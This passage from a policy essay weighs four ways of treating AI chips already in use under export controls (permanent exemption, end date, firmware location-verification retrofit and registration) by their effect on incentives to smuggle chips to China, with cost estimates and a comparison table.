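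Unlike a power plant, which can also only be sold to companies willing to run it on the same site under the same state's rules, a chip can move to whoever values it most. An exempt server in Southeast Asia may be worth $550,000 to its owner and several times as much in Shenzhen. The large price gap means that the law, the risk of prosecution and the difficulty of finding an honest trading partner still deter most owners, but also that a successful smuggler can earn a lot.

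Regulators know where the power plants are, but they may have no record of a chip. A hidden chip stays valuable to an owner who wants secrecy even after its exemption ends, as long as nobody finds it, whereas a plant's exemption is worth nothing once it legally ends.

### Four ways to treat chips already in use

Under a permanent exemption, lawful owners would keep chips that nobody had to monitor, and some of those chips could later move into the hidden market. Perhaps as many as 5 million H100-equivalents are outside both the United States and China. If a tenth of them reached China, that would be up to 500,000, or three quarters of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. This would hold down the premium on untracked chips, but it would be worse for export controls than a high premium because more chips would reach the companies that the controls are meant to stop.

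An **exemption with an end date** would reduce the value of secrecy to owners who intend to obey the law, but only if the date came soon. Suppose secrecy is worth $10,000 in a chip's first year and a third less each year after that, as computing gets cheaper. A permanent exemption is then worth about $30,000. One that ends after two years is worth about $17,000, and one that ends after five years is worth about $26,000, or 87 percent as much as a permanent one. Even a five-year limit would therefore be close to no limit for chips, though a 20-year limit might have made sense for coal plants. An end date would do nothing about chips that owners are hiding, and some owners might sell into the hidden market shortly before the exemption ended.

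A software retrofit would end the exemption for many lawful owners almost at once. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would only have to update the firmware, the basic software that runs a chip. Transformer cites research that puts the cost of the update at under $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year.

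The update wouldn't cover chips without signed attestation, such as the A100, and owners with something to hide wouldn't install it. These untracked chips would become scarcer and so more expensive. Someone would also have to follow up when a chip failed to respond, and Mulligan points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security is badly short of money and staff.

A **duty to register existing chips** would also cover old models. Each owner would report the model, serial number, address and holder by a deadline. Registration wouldn't show that a chip was still at its address a year later, but someone would have to account for it if an inspector found it gone. Careful buyers would ask for proof of registration, so an unregistered chip would lose value in lawful markets. Its owner could then sell it only to buyers who didn't mind that it was unregistered, and if those buyers were scarce, they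 would get a discount too.

| Treatment | Effect on a lawful owner's chip | Likely effect on prices in the hidden market |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Stays untracked | Lower, because chips leak in |
| End date | Loses its secrecy value as the date nears | Lower before the date, higher after it |
| Software retrofit | Loses its secrecy value at once if the software works on it | Higher, because fewer chips can leak |
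| Registration | Gains value if registered, loses it if not | Higher, unless unregistered chips are plentiful |

Registration would be hard to enforce against a foreign owner who has stopped buying American hardware, but host governments could help. According to Stan, Malaysia told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the November rule, which suggests that it could reach most large owners in the country. The register could also record who held each chip on a date before officials announced the duty to register, so that anyone who sold chips in a hurry would have to explain the sale.

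Retrofitting and registration would complement each other. The software could check Hopper and newer chips cheaply and often, while inspectors could use the register to decide where to look for A100s and for chips that had stopped responding. Both measures would probably leave fewer untracked chips to smuggle but raise the price of those chips, making smuggling more tempting.
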